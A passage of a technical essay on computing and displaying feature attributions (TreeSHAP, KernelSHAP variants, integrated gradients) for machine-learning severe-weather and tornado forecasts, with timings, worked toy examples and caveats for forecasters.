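Interventional TreeSHAP used to be much slower, because the program compared every new case with every background case. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, removed most of this repetition. For each leaf, their program groups the background cases by which tests they pass on the path to it, and counts each group once. It then stores the attributions for every possible pattern of passes and failures. To explain a new case, the program looks up the case's pattern at each leaf.

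In a test on fraud-detection data, the program explained 472,432 transactions against 118,108 background cases in 12 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best earlier method took 245 seconds. But the trees were only six levels deep, and the work of preparing the stored values roughly triples with each extra level. Nadel and Wettenstein caution that older methods may be faster for very deep trees or small data sets. Thirty storms are a small data set, but a warning office could prepare the stored values before a shift, since they depend only on the model and the background cases.

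Developers should also check which background cases their software uses. Nadel and Wettenstein found that the standard SHAP package used only the first 100 rows of a larger background set. If a file of past storms were in date order, those 100 rows might all come from a few weeks of spring, and the attributions for an August storm would then be relative to spring weather.

### Newer algorithms and their timings

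The fastest recent versions of path-dependent TreeSHAP replace the bookkeeping by subset size with an average over probabilities. To find the attribution for shear, suppose that each other input is revealed with probability $p$. In the toy model, revealing shear then raises the output by $0.2 + 0.2p$ on average. The increase is 0.2 when the cloud base is always hidden and 0.4 when it is always revealed. Averaging over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value:

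$$\phi_{\text{shear}} = \int_0^1 (0.2 + 0.2p)\,dp = 0.3$$

For real trees, the expression inside the integral is a longer polynomial, but a computer can integrate it by evaluating it at a few well-chosen values of $p$. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight, which gives the exact integral, apart from rounding, if no path tests more than 16 different inputs. Eight values were also accurate to the limit of ordinary computer precision on their deepest model, where paths tested up to 48 different inputs.

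On 12 benchmark models, the method took between 0.002 and 7.7 seconds to explain 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor, 1.06 to 10.6 times faster than TreeSHAP. On a graphics processor it took at most 2.7 seconds and was 1.8 to 7 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP wherever GPUTreeSHAP could run. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, has adopted the method, so many developers can get it by updating their software.

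Those are batch times. Mohammadi and colleagues came closer to measuring latency by timing complete requests on a graphics processor, including the transfer of data. They compared a tree version of their own method with the two others:

| Trees and number of cases per request | Mohammadi and colleagues | Quadrature-TreeSHAP in XGBoost | GPUTreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tree with 256 leaves, 1 case | 0.4 ms | 1.3 ms | 2.4 ms |
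| 1 tree with 16,384 leaves, 10 cases | 2.0 ms | 121.8 ms | 22.3 ms |
| 32 trees with 128 leaves each and 100 inputs, 64 cases | 2.1 ms | 1.5 ms | 6.1 ms |

The 121.8 milliseconds are probably due more to the software than to the algorithm. XGBoost rebuilt its representation of the tree and sent it to the graphics processor for every request, while Mohammadi and colleagues kept theirs loaded. They used synthetic data and fairly small models, but even the slowest request in the table took only about an eighth of a second. For tree models of this size, computing exact Shapley values should take far less time than a forecaster needs to read them.

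On very deep trees, some algorithms add and subtract huge intermediate numbers, and rounding errors grow until they exceed the answer itself. Wettenstein and colleagues found that TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32. Mohammadi and colleagues tested text-classification forests with trees up to 100 levels deep, where TreeSHAP's attributions should have added up to the forecast but were off by around a billion. Linear TreeSHAP, a faster variant, did far worse, and Li and colleagues measured errors up to $10^{15}$ times those of their own stable algorithm.

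Rounding is a form of estimation error, but running the same program for longer doesn't remove it. It is easy to detect because the attributions no longer add up to the forecast. Developers who explain deep forests should check this sum for every case and switch to a numerically stable algorithm if it doesn't match the forecast.

Li and colleagues prove that even exactly computed Shapley values cannot always identify which set of inputs did most to raise a forecast. For some pairs of sets, in the worst case, the values are no more reliable than a random guess. One number per input is too little information to describe how every combination of inputs behaves.

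### Explaining severe-weather outlooks

Colorado State University's severe-weather system, a forest with thousands of inputs, illustrates these choices. It predicts the daily probability of tornadoes, severe hail and severe wind up to three days ahead, and of any severe weather up to eight days ahead. NOAA made the forecasts operational in spring 2024. Forecasters use them for outlooks, so a delay of a few minutes matters less than it would for warnings.

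Mazurek (2025), in *Insights from Machine Learning-Based Forecasts of Convective Hazards and Environments*, applied tree interpreter to two years of these forecasts, from 2021 and 2022, made two to four days ahead. To forecast for one point on the map, the system of forests uses 15 weather variables at 49 surrounding grid points and 9 times of day, which makes 6,615 inputs. (It also uses latitude, longitude and the date, which the study left out because they had little influence.)

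Mazurek chose tree interpreter over TreeSHAP mainly because it is faster with so many inputs, and forecasters would need the explanations in real time. *Ingredients-Based Explainability*, an earlier conference presentation by Mazurek, Hill and colleagues (2024), also recommended it as straightforward to interpret. Mazurek acknowledges that tree interpreter weights contributions inconsistently but reports no timings, so it is hard to tell how much time the choice saved.

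About 3,400 grid points cover the contiguous United States at the system's half-degree spacing. At the 140 milliseconds per case that Tolay measured for a random forest, TreeSHAP would need roughly eight minutes for one hazard. The newer method of Mohammadi and colleagues took 4 to 60 milliseconds per case on their text-classification forests, so it would need roughly 13 seconds to three and a half minutes. The Colorado State forests may be slower or faster than these, but speed now looks like a weaker reason to choose tree interpreter, especially for a forecast issued days ahead.

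No forecaster could read 6,615 contributions for every grid point. Because contributions add up, Mazurek could sum them over the 49 surrounding points and the 9 times to get one value per variable, and draw a map for each of the 15 variables. Keeping the times separate shows how each variable's influence changes through the day. Summing probably also makes the explanation more reliable. Neighbouring grid points have similar weather, so which of them a tree tests is partly chance, and the sum doesn't depend on how the contributions are split among those points. But summing can also hide large contributions, because a positive one from one point and a negative one from another cancel out.

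In a tornado forecast for 29 November 2022, the maps for 21:00 UTC showed that instability raised the tornado probabilities over east Texas, southern Arkansas and much of Louisiana and Mississippi, and lowered them farther northeast. A forecaster who thought the weather model had overestimated instability would know where to distrust the tornado forecast.

The maps showed contributions only where the forecast probability reached the lowest level used in official outlooks, such as 2% for tornadoes. This made them easier to read but left out why the probability was lower elsewhere, which a forecaster worried about a missed event would need to know.

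Over the two years, instability and forecast rainfall raised the probabilities in most places. Temperature and moisture variables had more influence than wind variables, especially in summer. The height of the cloud base mattered more for tornadoes than for hail or wind, as earlier storm research suggests. Contributions were largest from late afternoon to evening, when most severe weather occurs, although the inputs did not include the time of day.

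Mazurek takes this agreement with meteorological knowledge as a reason for forecasters to trust the system. The agreement is reasonable evidence that the forests learned something sensible, but weak evidence that tree interpreter divided the credit correctly, because instability itself peaks in the afternoon and many different ways of dividing the credit would give it more influence then. The study did not compare tree interpreter's contributions with Shapley values or test them by changing the inputs. The choice of method may also matter, since forecast rainfall ranked much lower in earlier studies of the same system that used a different measure of importance.

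Loken and colleagues used tree interpreter to rank the inputs of forests that predicted next-day severe weather. Variables describing the simulated storms ranked first, combined indices of severe-weather potential second, and variables describing the surrounding air last. They also trained forests without the last group, and these generally performed as well as the full ones or better. This result supports the overall ranking, but it doesn't test the explanation of any single forecast, and a retrained forest may use its remaining inputs differently.

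One of Mazurek's results conflicted with meteorological knowledge. Wind shear in the lowest part of the atmosphere is especially important for tornadoes, and shear through a deeper layer for hail. But the contributions gave the shallower of the system's two shear variables more influence on hail forecasts, and the deeper one more influence on tornado forecasts. Mazurek suggests that the cause could be a flaw in training, a gap in scientific understanding, or the way high terrain changes the depth of the layers. Tree interpreter itself could also be the cause, because the two shear variables overlap and the credit each receives depends on where it appears in the trees. If the reversed pattern disappeared when TreeSHAP was run on a sample of the same forecasts, tree interpreter's dependence on split order would be the likely explanation.

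## Sampling fewer model runs

TreeSHAP uses a model's branches, so it does not work on a neural network, which has none, or on a model hosted by another organisation if the forecasting office cannot inspect it. If a program can still run the model on inputs it selects, it can estimate Shapley values from a sample of runs. The estimation error depends mainly on how many runs fit into the time available.

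### Random orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value directly, but uses a few hundred random orders of the inputs in place of all of them:

1. Shuffle the inputs into a random order and pick a past storm at random.
2. Run the model on the past storm.
3. Replace the past storm's values with the current storm's, one input at a time in the shuffled order, and run the model after each replacement.
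4. Credit each change in the output to the input just replaced.
5. Repeat with a new order and a new past storm, then average the credits for each input.

With 30 inputs, one order takes 31 model runs. The credits in each order add up to the difference between the two storms' forecasts, so attributions from a single order pass a check of their sum but may still be badly wrong.

If the credit given to an input varies from order to order with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the input's average credit over $m$ orders is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

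Suppose a tornado model has 30 inputs and the two leading attributions for a storm are 0.12 for rotation and 0.10 for shear. Each credit has a standard deviation of 0.10 per order. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two attributions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{m} + \frac{0.10^2}{m}}$$

which comes to 0.01 when $m$ is 200. The gap of 0.02 is then two standard errors, and sampling would put the two inputs in the wrong order only about 2% of the time. At 31 runs per order, that takes 6,200 runs, or 6.2 seconds if each run takes a millisecond. Explaining 30 storms one after another would take just over three minutes. If the gap were 0.01, a single storm would need about 25 seconds.

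The errors in the two credits are often not independent, because both credits come from the same orders. In the toy tornado model, shear gets 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, and the cloud base gets the other amount. Each credit has a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the example. But the two always differ by 0.2 in one direction or the other, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 rather than the 0.14 that independent errors would give. With errors correlated this way, the example would need 400 orders and 12.4 seconds. A program can avoid assuming independence by recording the difference between the two credits in every order and measuring how much it varies.

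### A regression over subsets

In permutation sampling, each run helps to estimate at most two attributions. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses every run for all of them. The program reveals a random subset $S$ of the inputs, computes the average output $v(S)$, and repeats this for many subsets. It then fits a linear formula that predicts $v(S)$ from the list of revealed inputs, and the coefficients are the attributions:

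$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The sum leaves out the empty and full subsets, where the formula has to match the model exactly. As a result, $\phi_0$ is the average output, and the attributions add up to the difference between the forecast and that average. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values.

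In the toy model, the average output is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.8, so the two attributions have to sum to 0.6. Revealing either shear or the cloud base alone raises the output by only 0.2. The regression finds the two numbers that sum to 0.6 and lie closest to 0.2 and 0.2, which are 0.3 and 0.3.

The weights strongly favour very small and very large subsets. With 30 inputs, a subset that reveals one input weighs about 40 million times as much as a subset that reveals 15. But there are only 30 single-input subsets, compared with 155 million subsets of 15. KernelSHAP draws subsets in proportion to their weights, so it reveals a single input about eight times as often as it reveals 15.

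Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that in practice KernelSHAP's error also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, and that almost all of the error is random scatter, with very little bias. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP estimates the interventional version of the Shapley values by default. That version includes model runs on impossible storms.

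LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a linear formula to sampled runs. It makes altered copies of the case, gives the most weight to those that resemble the original, and can penalise complicated formulas. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's weights, which its developers chose by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values. Its attributions may not add up to the forecast, or an input's attribution may shrink when that input starts to contribute more. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) report in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that LIME's standard software keeps only a set number of inputs by default. Leaving out the others can also reduce fidelity.

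### Rankings that change with the random seed

A program's random seed determines which subsets or orders it draws. With too few draws, two forecasters who request the same explanation with different seeds could see different inputs ranked highest.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured this for a neural network that judges whether restaurant reviews are positive. They explained 500 reviews with five seeds each and compared the rankings of the words:

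| Method | Words shared by two top-five lists | Rank correlation | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 1.1 | 0.16 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 2.5 | 0.37 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 3.7 | 0.63 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 3.4 | 0.84 | 184 |

With 200 samples, a typical number at the time, two runs agreed on about one of the five most important words. Mean squared error was a poor indicator of this disagreement because it rounded to zero even for the 25-sample runs, whose rankings were almost unrelated.

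Stability fell as the reviews got longer, and a long review has far more inputs than most storm models that use tabular data. Yang and colleagues also describe a version of KernelSHAP that draws each subset independently. Newer versions do considerably better, so the paper's figures are now mainly of historical interest, but instability is still a problem.

Goldwasser and Hooker later tested how much of each ranking they could confirm statistically, using neural networks with 12 to 30 inputs and data closer to a storm model's. On German credit data, with 20 inputs, they could not confirm even the top input for more than a quarter of the cases when they allowed a 5% chance of error. A forecaster could not tell whether an unconfirmed ranking was right.

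### More accuracy from the same number of runs

The easiest improvement is to sample in pairs. For each subset of inputs the program reveals, it also runs the model with that subset hidden and all the other inputs revealed. In Covert and Lee's tests on four data sets, pairing cut the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, or about nine on average.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing works so well. Any $v(S)$ is the sum of a part that changes sign when the revealed and hidden inputs are swapped and a part that stays the same. Only the first part affects the Shapley values. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels the second part, which would otherwise add noise.

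Pairing also accounts for interactions between two inputs, such as shear and cloud base. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved that paired KernelSHAP gives the same attributions as a larger regression with a term for every pair of inputs. If a model has no interactions among three or more inputs, the attributions are exact once there are enough subsets to fit that larger regression. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) had already established this special case in *Shapley Values*.

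Accuracy also depends on which subsets the program samples. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) calculated how strongly each subset can influence the regression. They concluded that a program should draw every subset size equally often, whereas KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets more often. Their method, Leverage SHAP, had about half the squared error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP package. On data about crime in US communities, with ten samples per input, its typical error was about 10% of the overall size of the attributions, compared with 13% for the packaged KernelSHAP and 30% for a basic version without pairing.

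Sampling also scales well with the number of inputs, $n$. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), a number of samples proportional to $n\log^2 n$ is enough for Leverage SHAP, and one proportional to $n\log^4 n$ is enough for KernelSHAP, while the exact calculation grows with $2^n$.

OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose, adds the most important interactions among three or more inputs to the regression. It finds them by fitting boosted trees to the runs it has already made. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths, with about 100 sampled subsets per input:

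| Method | Tree model, 30 inputs | Image network, 16 inputs | Text network, 14 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 110 | 120 | 620 |
| Leverage SHAP | 32 | 35 | 77 |
| OddSHAP | 4.2 | 13 | 46 |

OddSHAP's advantage over Leverage SHAP is nearly eightfold on the tree model but less than threefold on the two neural networks. The networks are the more relevant test because developers can compute exact Shapley values for trees.

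Explanations can also take longer than these sample counts suggest. For the tree model, each $v(S)$ was an average over 50 background cases, so the 2,281 sampled subsets required about 114,000 model runs. At a millisecond each, those runs would take nearly two minutes, unless the model can process many cases at once. The 6.2-second example avoids these extra runs by using one past storm per order, but its estimates scatter more.

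The newest methods choose subsets as they go. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) keeps a statistical model of $v(S)$ and picks the pair of subsets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations, but choosing the subsets takes time. OddSHAP was still faster when each evaluation took a hundredth of a second, and ShapleyOG was faster when each took a tenth of a second or more. At a tenth of a second, even 256 evaluations in sequence take 26 seconds, which would suit an outlook better than a warning.

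### Grouping inputs

A program can also treat several inputs as one and reveal or hide them together. *PolySHAP*'s image tests, for example, divide each picture into 9 to 16 patches instead of treating each pixel as an input. If developers sorted the example's 30 inputs into eight groups, one order would take 9 runs instead of 31, so 200 orders would take 1.8 seconds. Eight groups also have only 256 subsets, so the program could compute every one and avoid the error from sampling subsets. Grouping correlated inputs also keeps their values consistent, as in Flora and colleagues' tests.

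Grouping inputs reduces the number of model runs, but it also changes the quantity being calculated. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 0.6 only when the program has revealed rotation, shear and cloud base together. Each input then has a Shapley value of 0.2. If shear and cloud base are combined into one group called "environment", rotation and environment have equal roles, so each gets 0.3. The separate values for shear and cloud base add up to 0.4. A developer who compared the group's value with that sum would find a difference that more sampling could not remove.

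The group's single score also doesn't show which input mattered, and opposing effects can cancel, as they can in Mazurek's sums. If shear raises a tornado probability by 6 percentage points and a high cloud base lowers it by 8, the group might score about −2, which would make the environment look almost irrelevant. A forecaster watching a storm like the one in Nevada would miss the fact they needed. It is safer to group inputs that measure nearly the same thing, such as several radar estimates of rotation, and to keep separate any input that forecasters routinely weigh themselves.

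### When to stop

A fixed number of samples wastes time on easy storms and may be too small for hard ones. Covert and Lee's rule is to stop when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction $t$ of the range $R$, the distance between the highest and lowest attributions. Because the error shrinks predictably, a program can also forecast how many samples it will need:

$$\hat N = \left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{t\,R}\right)^2$$

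where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation per sample. If the attributions in the 30-input example run from −0.08 to 0.12, the range is 0.20. A threshold of 5% then requires 100 orders and 3.1 seconds, and a threshold of 1% requires 2,500 orders and 78 seconds. After 100 orders, though, the gap between rotation and shear is only 1.4 standard errors, so their order is still in doubt.

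Goldwasser and Hooker aim at the ranking itself. To separate inputs $i$ and $j$ at error level $\alpha$, each needs about

$$m = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

samples, where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% level. The example's numbers give 192, close to the 200 orders used earlier.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch, and stopping as soon as the top inputs look separate, raises the error rate above the stated level because each check is another chance for a random difference to pass. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two methods that avoid this. When StableSHAP cannot separate two inputs, it discards their samples, estimates how many it needs, and tests the pair again on new samples. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples but requires stronger evidence at each check. Both methods kept their errors within the chosen level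 whenever they finished. SPRT-SHAP usually failed to confirm the order of the top five inputs within its budget, although it could confirm which five they were.

For a warning desk, knowing the top three inputs is probably more useful than knowing their exact order. Near-ties also take a long time to resolve. If the attributions for rotation and shear differed by 0.002, separating them would take about 20,000 orders and more than ten minutes, and the difference could hardly affect a decision. *SHAP@k* (2023) allows for near-ties by accepting an input just outside the true top few if its attribution is within a set tolerance. An operational program would also need a time limit and a way to display whatever was still unresolved when time ran out.

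### Showing the uncertainty to a forecaster

Covert and Lee draw a 95% interval on each bar of an explanation. After 200 orders in the example, a forecaster would see rotation at 12 percentage points and shear at 10, each plus or minus 1.4. The intervals overlap even though the inputs differ by two standard errors, so someone comparing the bars by eye would think the ranking less certain than it is. In a simpler display, the program would compare the inputs, ranking them if they pass the test and marking them as tied if they don't.

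The sign needs more care than the order. If the interval for cloud-base height includes zero, the sample does not establish whether the cloud base raised or lowered the probability. The display should mark the direction as unclear, because an arrow or a colour would suggest a direction that might reverse with another seed.

Forecasters could also mistake "give or take 1.4 points" for uncertainty about the tornado. The interval covers only sampling error, not the effect of defining a hidden input differently or whether the forecast is right. A label such as "calculation error" would be clearer than a bare plus-or-minus sign.

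Sampling can also change an explanation when the storm itself hasn't changed. If the program draws new orders at each two-minute refresh, for example, rotation and shear may swap places. Reusing the same orders and past storms each time would prevent much of this, because successive explanations would contain similar errors that largely cancel when the forecaster compares them. Each explanation would still contain those errors, so the program should keep showing the intervals, since a steady display can still be inaccurate.

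## Gradient explanations for neural-network forecasts

A storm model with 30 inputs is small enough to explain by sampling, but many neural networks forecast from entire weather maps. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that forecasts the weather over France one hour ahead. The network reads 21 variables at each point of a 512-by-640 grid, or about 6.9 million inputs. Permutation sampling changes one input at a time, so going through them once in random order would take about 6.9 million model runs, or eight days at a tenth of a second per run.

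Hiding whole patches of the map at once takes far fewer runs, but the results are still noisy. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, RISE, on Aurora, Microsoft's global weather model. Two explanation maps of the same forecast had an average correlation of only 0.06 when each was made with 32 random masks, and 0.68 when each was made with 1,024.

A gradient is much faster to compute. It is a list of slopes, one per input, each giving the change in the output per unit change in that input. A network's layers consist of simple operations whose slopes are easy to compute. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, combines these slopes layer by layer from the output back to the inputs. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the inputs and takes a small multiple of the time needed to make the forecast, however many inputs there are.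 For the French network, the whole calculation took 0.37 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor.

The backward pass has to start from a single number, for which Essafouri and colleagues used the average rainfall in a box around Paris. Explaining the rainfall in 30 towns separately would take 30 passes, or about 11 seconds on the same laptop.

Meteorologists have long computed such slopes for physical weather models with an adjoint model, a companion program that takes a lot of work to write. According to *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), backpropagating to a network's inputs is equivalent, and standard software does it automatically.

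### Four ways to use the gradient

Let $f(x)$ be the forecast number and $x_i$ one of the inputs. The plain gradient, also called saliency, is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the input's current value.

Integrated gradients compares the current inputs with a baseline $x'$, such as average weather. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the current inputs, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies it by the input's total change:

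$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the program replaces the integral with an average over $N$ points on the line.

A smoothed gradient, or SmoothGrad, averages the plain gradient over $N$ copies of the inputs, each with different random noise $\varepsilon_j$:

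$$\text{SG}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}$$

Essafouri and colleagues timed three of the four methods on the French grid. Gradient times input adds only one multiplication per input to the plain gradient, so it should take about as long.

| Method | Backward passes | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | about 0.4 (estimate) |
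| Smoothed gradient | 20 | 7.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 | 8.78 |

Developers can use completeness to check whether they have enough points. With 64 points, Koprolin and colleagues found a gap of less than 1% in seven of nine test cases and about 3% in the worst. But Aurora's inputs include both the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and the total covers the attributions for both. Their map shows only the attributions for the current weather, so its numbers may not add up to the total even when the calculation is accurate.

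### When the slope is zero

A plain gradient can miss the input that determined the forecast. Suppose a network's tornado probability rises by 4 percentage points for each metre per second of rotation until it levels off at 80% at 20 metres per second. For a storm rotating at 30 metres per second, the gradient is zero because slightly more or less rotation would not change the forecast. Gradient times input is therefore also zero, even though the probability would have been 0% without any rotation.

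This is called saturation, and integrated gradients handles it well. On the line from no rotation to 30 metres per second, the slope is 4 points per metre per second for the first two-thirds and zero for the rest. The average slope is 2.67, and multiplying it by 30 gives the full 80 points. If the program measured the slope at only four evenly spaced places, it would get 90 points, and with 20 places it would get 78. The completeness check would reveal both errors.

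Smoothing often doesn't help. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, almost none of the noisy copies would fall below 20, and the average slope would stay near zero.

Networks that output probabilities can also saturate at the last step, where an S-shaped function converts a score into a probability $p$. The slope of this function is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.008 at 99.2%. Near certainty, the gradients for all the inputs shrink by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But a forecaster comparing two storms might think that the network had hardly used the radar data for the more dangerous one. Developers can avoid this by taking the gradient of the score instead of the probability.

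### Slopes and contributions

Using the plain gradient as an attribution replaces the contribution of an input's current value with the effect of a small change in that value. These two quantities can have opposite signs.

Suppose a tornado probability falls by 2 percentage points for every 100 metres of cloud-base height, and the average height is 1,000 metres. A storm with a cloud base at 600 metres then has a probability 8 points higher than one at the average height. The slope is still negative, because raising the cloud base would lower the probability. A forecaster who read a negative slope as a negative contribution would wrongly conclude that the low cloud base had reduced the probability of a tornado.

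Gradient times input can be wrong in the same way. With the height in metres, it gives 600 × −0.02, or −12 points, because its implicit baseline is a storm whose cloud base is at ground level. If the developers had shifted the heights so their average was zero, the same formula would give +8.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared plain gradients with gradient-times-input methods on a network that imitates the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. The correlation between the two was between −0.08 and 0.02. When they ignored the signs, it rose as high as 0.35, so a display without signs would make the methods look more alike than they are.

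Integrated gradients is closer to the Shapley value, and earlier studies that Higgs and colleagues review found the two almost identical when both methods used the same baseline. They can still differ when inputs interact. If a network's output is 0.6 × rotation × shear², with both inputs going from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.3, because neither has any effect alone. Integrated gradients gives rotation 0.2 and shear 0.4, and using more integration points would not close this gap.

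### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline changes what the attribution measures. In the saturation example, a baseline of no rotation gives rotation 80 points. If the baseline is a typical nearby storm rotating at 15 metres per second, rotation gets only 20 points. If the baseline is the storm being forecast as it was ten minutes earlier, already rotating at 25 metres per second, rotation gets none. All three attributions are correct, but a forecaster who did not know the baseline could easily misread them.

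*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) showed that both the size and the pattern of attributions changed with the baseline for a network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of annual temperatures. Higgs and colleagues recount that a baseline of 0°C highlighted the tropics and subtropics, while the 1850–1880 average highlighted land and midlatitude oceans, which helped to explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period.

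For Aurora, Koprolin and colleagues use a blurred version of the current weather as the baseline. This is closer to the real weather than an all-zero map, but blurring preserves broad features. If a large mass of humid air covers the region, it will be in both the baseline and the forecast's inputs, so the explanation will attribute little of the rain to it. The average of recent storms in the same season is probably a more useful baseline for a warning forecaster, and the display should name the baseline.

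Even with a sensible baseline, points partway along the line can represent impossible weather. Sampling methods have the same problem when they fill in hidden inputs with values from other storms.

### Forecasts that take several steps

AI weather models usually forecast in steps, each using the previous step's output as its input. Explaining the last step in terms of the initial weather requires a backward pass through every step, which normally means keeping the intermediate results of all of them in memory.

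*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes this problem for GraphCast, a global model from Google DeepMind that forecasts six hours at a time. Because longer forecasts needed more memory, the study used a version with a 1-degree grid, which has a sixteenth as many points as the quarter-degree grid that Aurora uses. This is fine for studying the coarse model, but a weather service that used it to explain a finer model's forecasts would be explaining the wrong model. Discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later also saves memory, but it makes the explanation slower.

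The gradient maps also become less stable. Essafouri and colleagues added random noise to the high-altitude wind in their French network's input. Moderate noise worsened the forecasts by less than 1% but shifted the centre of the gradient map by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. The map's peak moved by up to about 32 kilometres for a one-hour forecast and 115 kilometres for a five-hour forecast. A forecaster using a single map to locate the weather system responsible for rain in Paris could therefore get its position wrong.

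Averaging these maps point by point, as a smoothed gradient does, blurs a moving peak into a broad smear. Essafouri and colleagues' WassersteinGrad computes the map that requires the least total movement to match all the noisy ones. It takes 14.6 seconds, and in one-hour forecasts its pattern was about 21 times more stable than the smoothed gradient's. But this version discards the signs. In five-hour forecasts, its fidelity on a deletion test was only slightly higher, at 0.762 compared with 0.757 for the smoothed gradient, and the difference was well within the statistical uncertainty.

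Stable explanations aren't always better. Bommer and colleagues' 2024 guide to evaluating explanations in climate science includes robustness as a criterion, meaning that small changes in the input should produce only small changes in the explanation. Higgs and colleagues object that the atmosphere itself reacts strongly to small changes near a tipping point, so a faithful explanation should change too.

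### Compact explanations of local forecasts

A gradient map with 300,000 points for each variable takes too long to read. *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting* (Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues, 2026) reduces each map to the centre, size and direction of an ellipse. The user picks a place and a forecast variable, such as rainfall in Paris, and the program draws the ellipse over the region that influenced the forecast most.

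In their Paris example, Essafouri and colleagues found that the ellipse for the east–west wind about 10 kilometres up was 3.7 times as large as the one for the wind near the ground. This makes physical sense because weather features tend to be broader high in the atmosphere. All the ellipses were centred roughly 40 to 50 kilometres south-west of the city, which fits the usual direction of the weather there.

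One study used smoothed gradients with 50 noisy copies of the input. At 0.37 seconds per pass, the speed of the laptop in the other study, this would take about 19 seconds. Summarising the result as an ellipse could easily save enough reading time to be worth the wait, but an ellipse omits a lot. If two separate weather systems influenced the rain, a single ellipse could be centred on the empty space between them.

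*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) warns that explaining large models such as GraphCast and AIFS can require a prohibitive amount of computation. It also notes that many methods assume the inputs are independent, and that tiny changes in the weather data can transform an explanation while barely affecting the forecast. The report was written at the technology company Eviden and published in February 2026 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose own model is AIFS.

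The warning about cost applies mainly to methods that run the model many times, since researchers already compute gradients for GraphCast and Aurora. Faster computers would help less with the other two problems. For forecasts of quantities such as wind speed, Mahendran and colleagues recommend explaining the difference from a reference value, for example why the forecast is 10 metres per second when the local norm is 5. They prefer methods that divide this difference among the inputs, such as integrated gradients, to plain gradients.

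ECMWF is also developing networks that forecast directly from observations. An explanation of such a forecast could show which satellite or weather station influenced it. This would help a forecaster who knew that one of the instruments was faulty.

### Tests against known answers

Researchers can test explanations more directly by inventing a problem with a known answer. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 458 grid points each. They gave each point its own nonlinear formula and added up the results to get a regional climate value, so each point's true contribution to that value is known. They trained a network to reproduce the value and compared its explanations with the true contributions.

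According to Higgs and colleagues, this benchmark confirmed that slopes and contributions are different quantities. But the benchmark is a sum, so its inputs don't interact, and without interactions integrated gradients and Shapley values are identical if they use the same baseline. The benchmark therefore can't show how much fidelity a developer loses by using one in place of the other when inputs do interact, for example when shear matters only if the cloud base is low.

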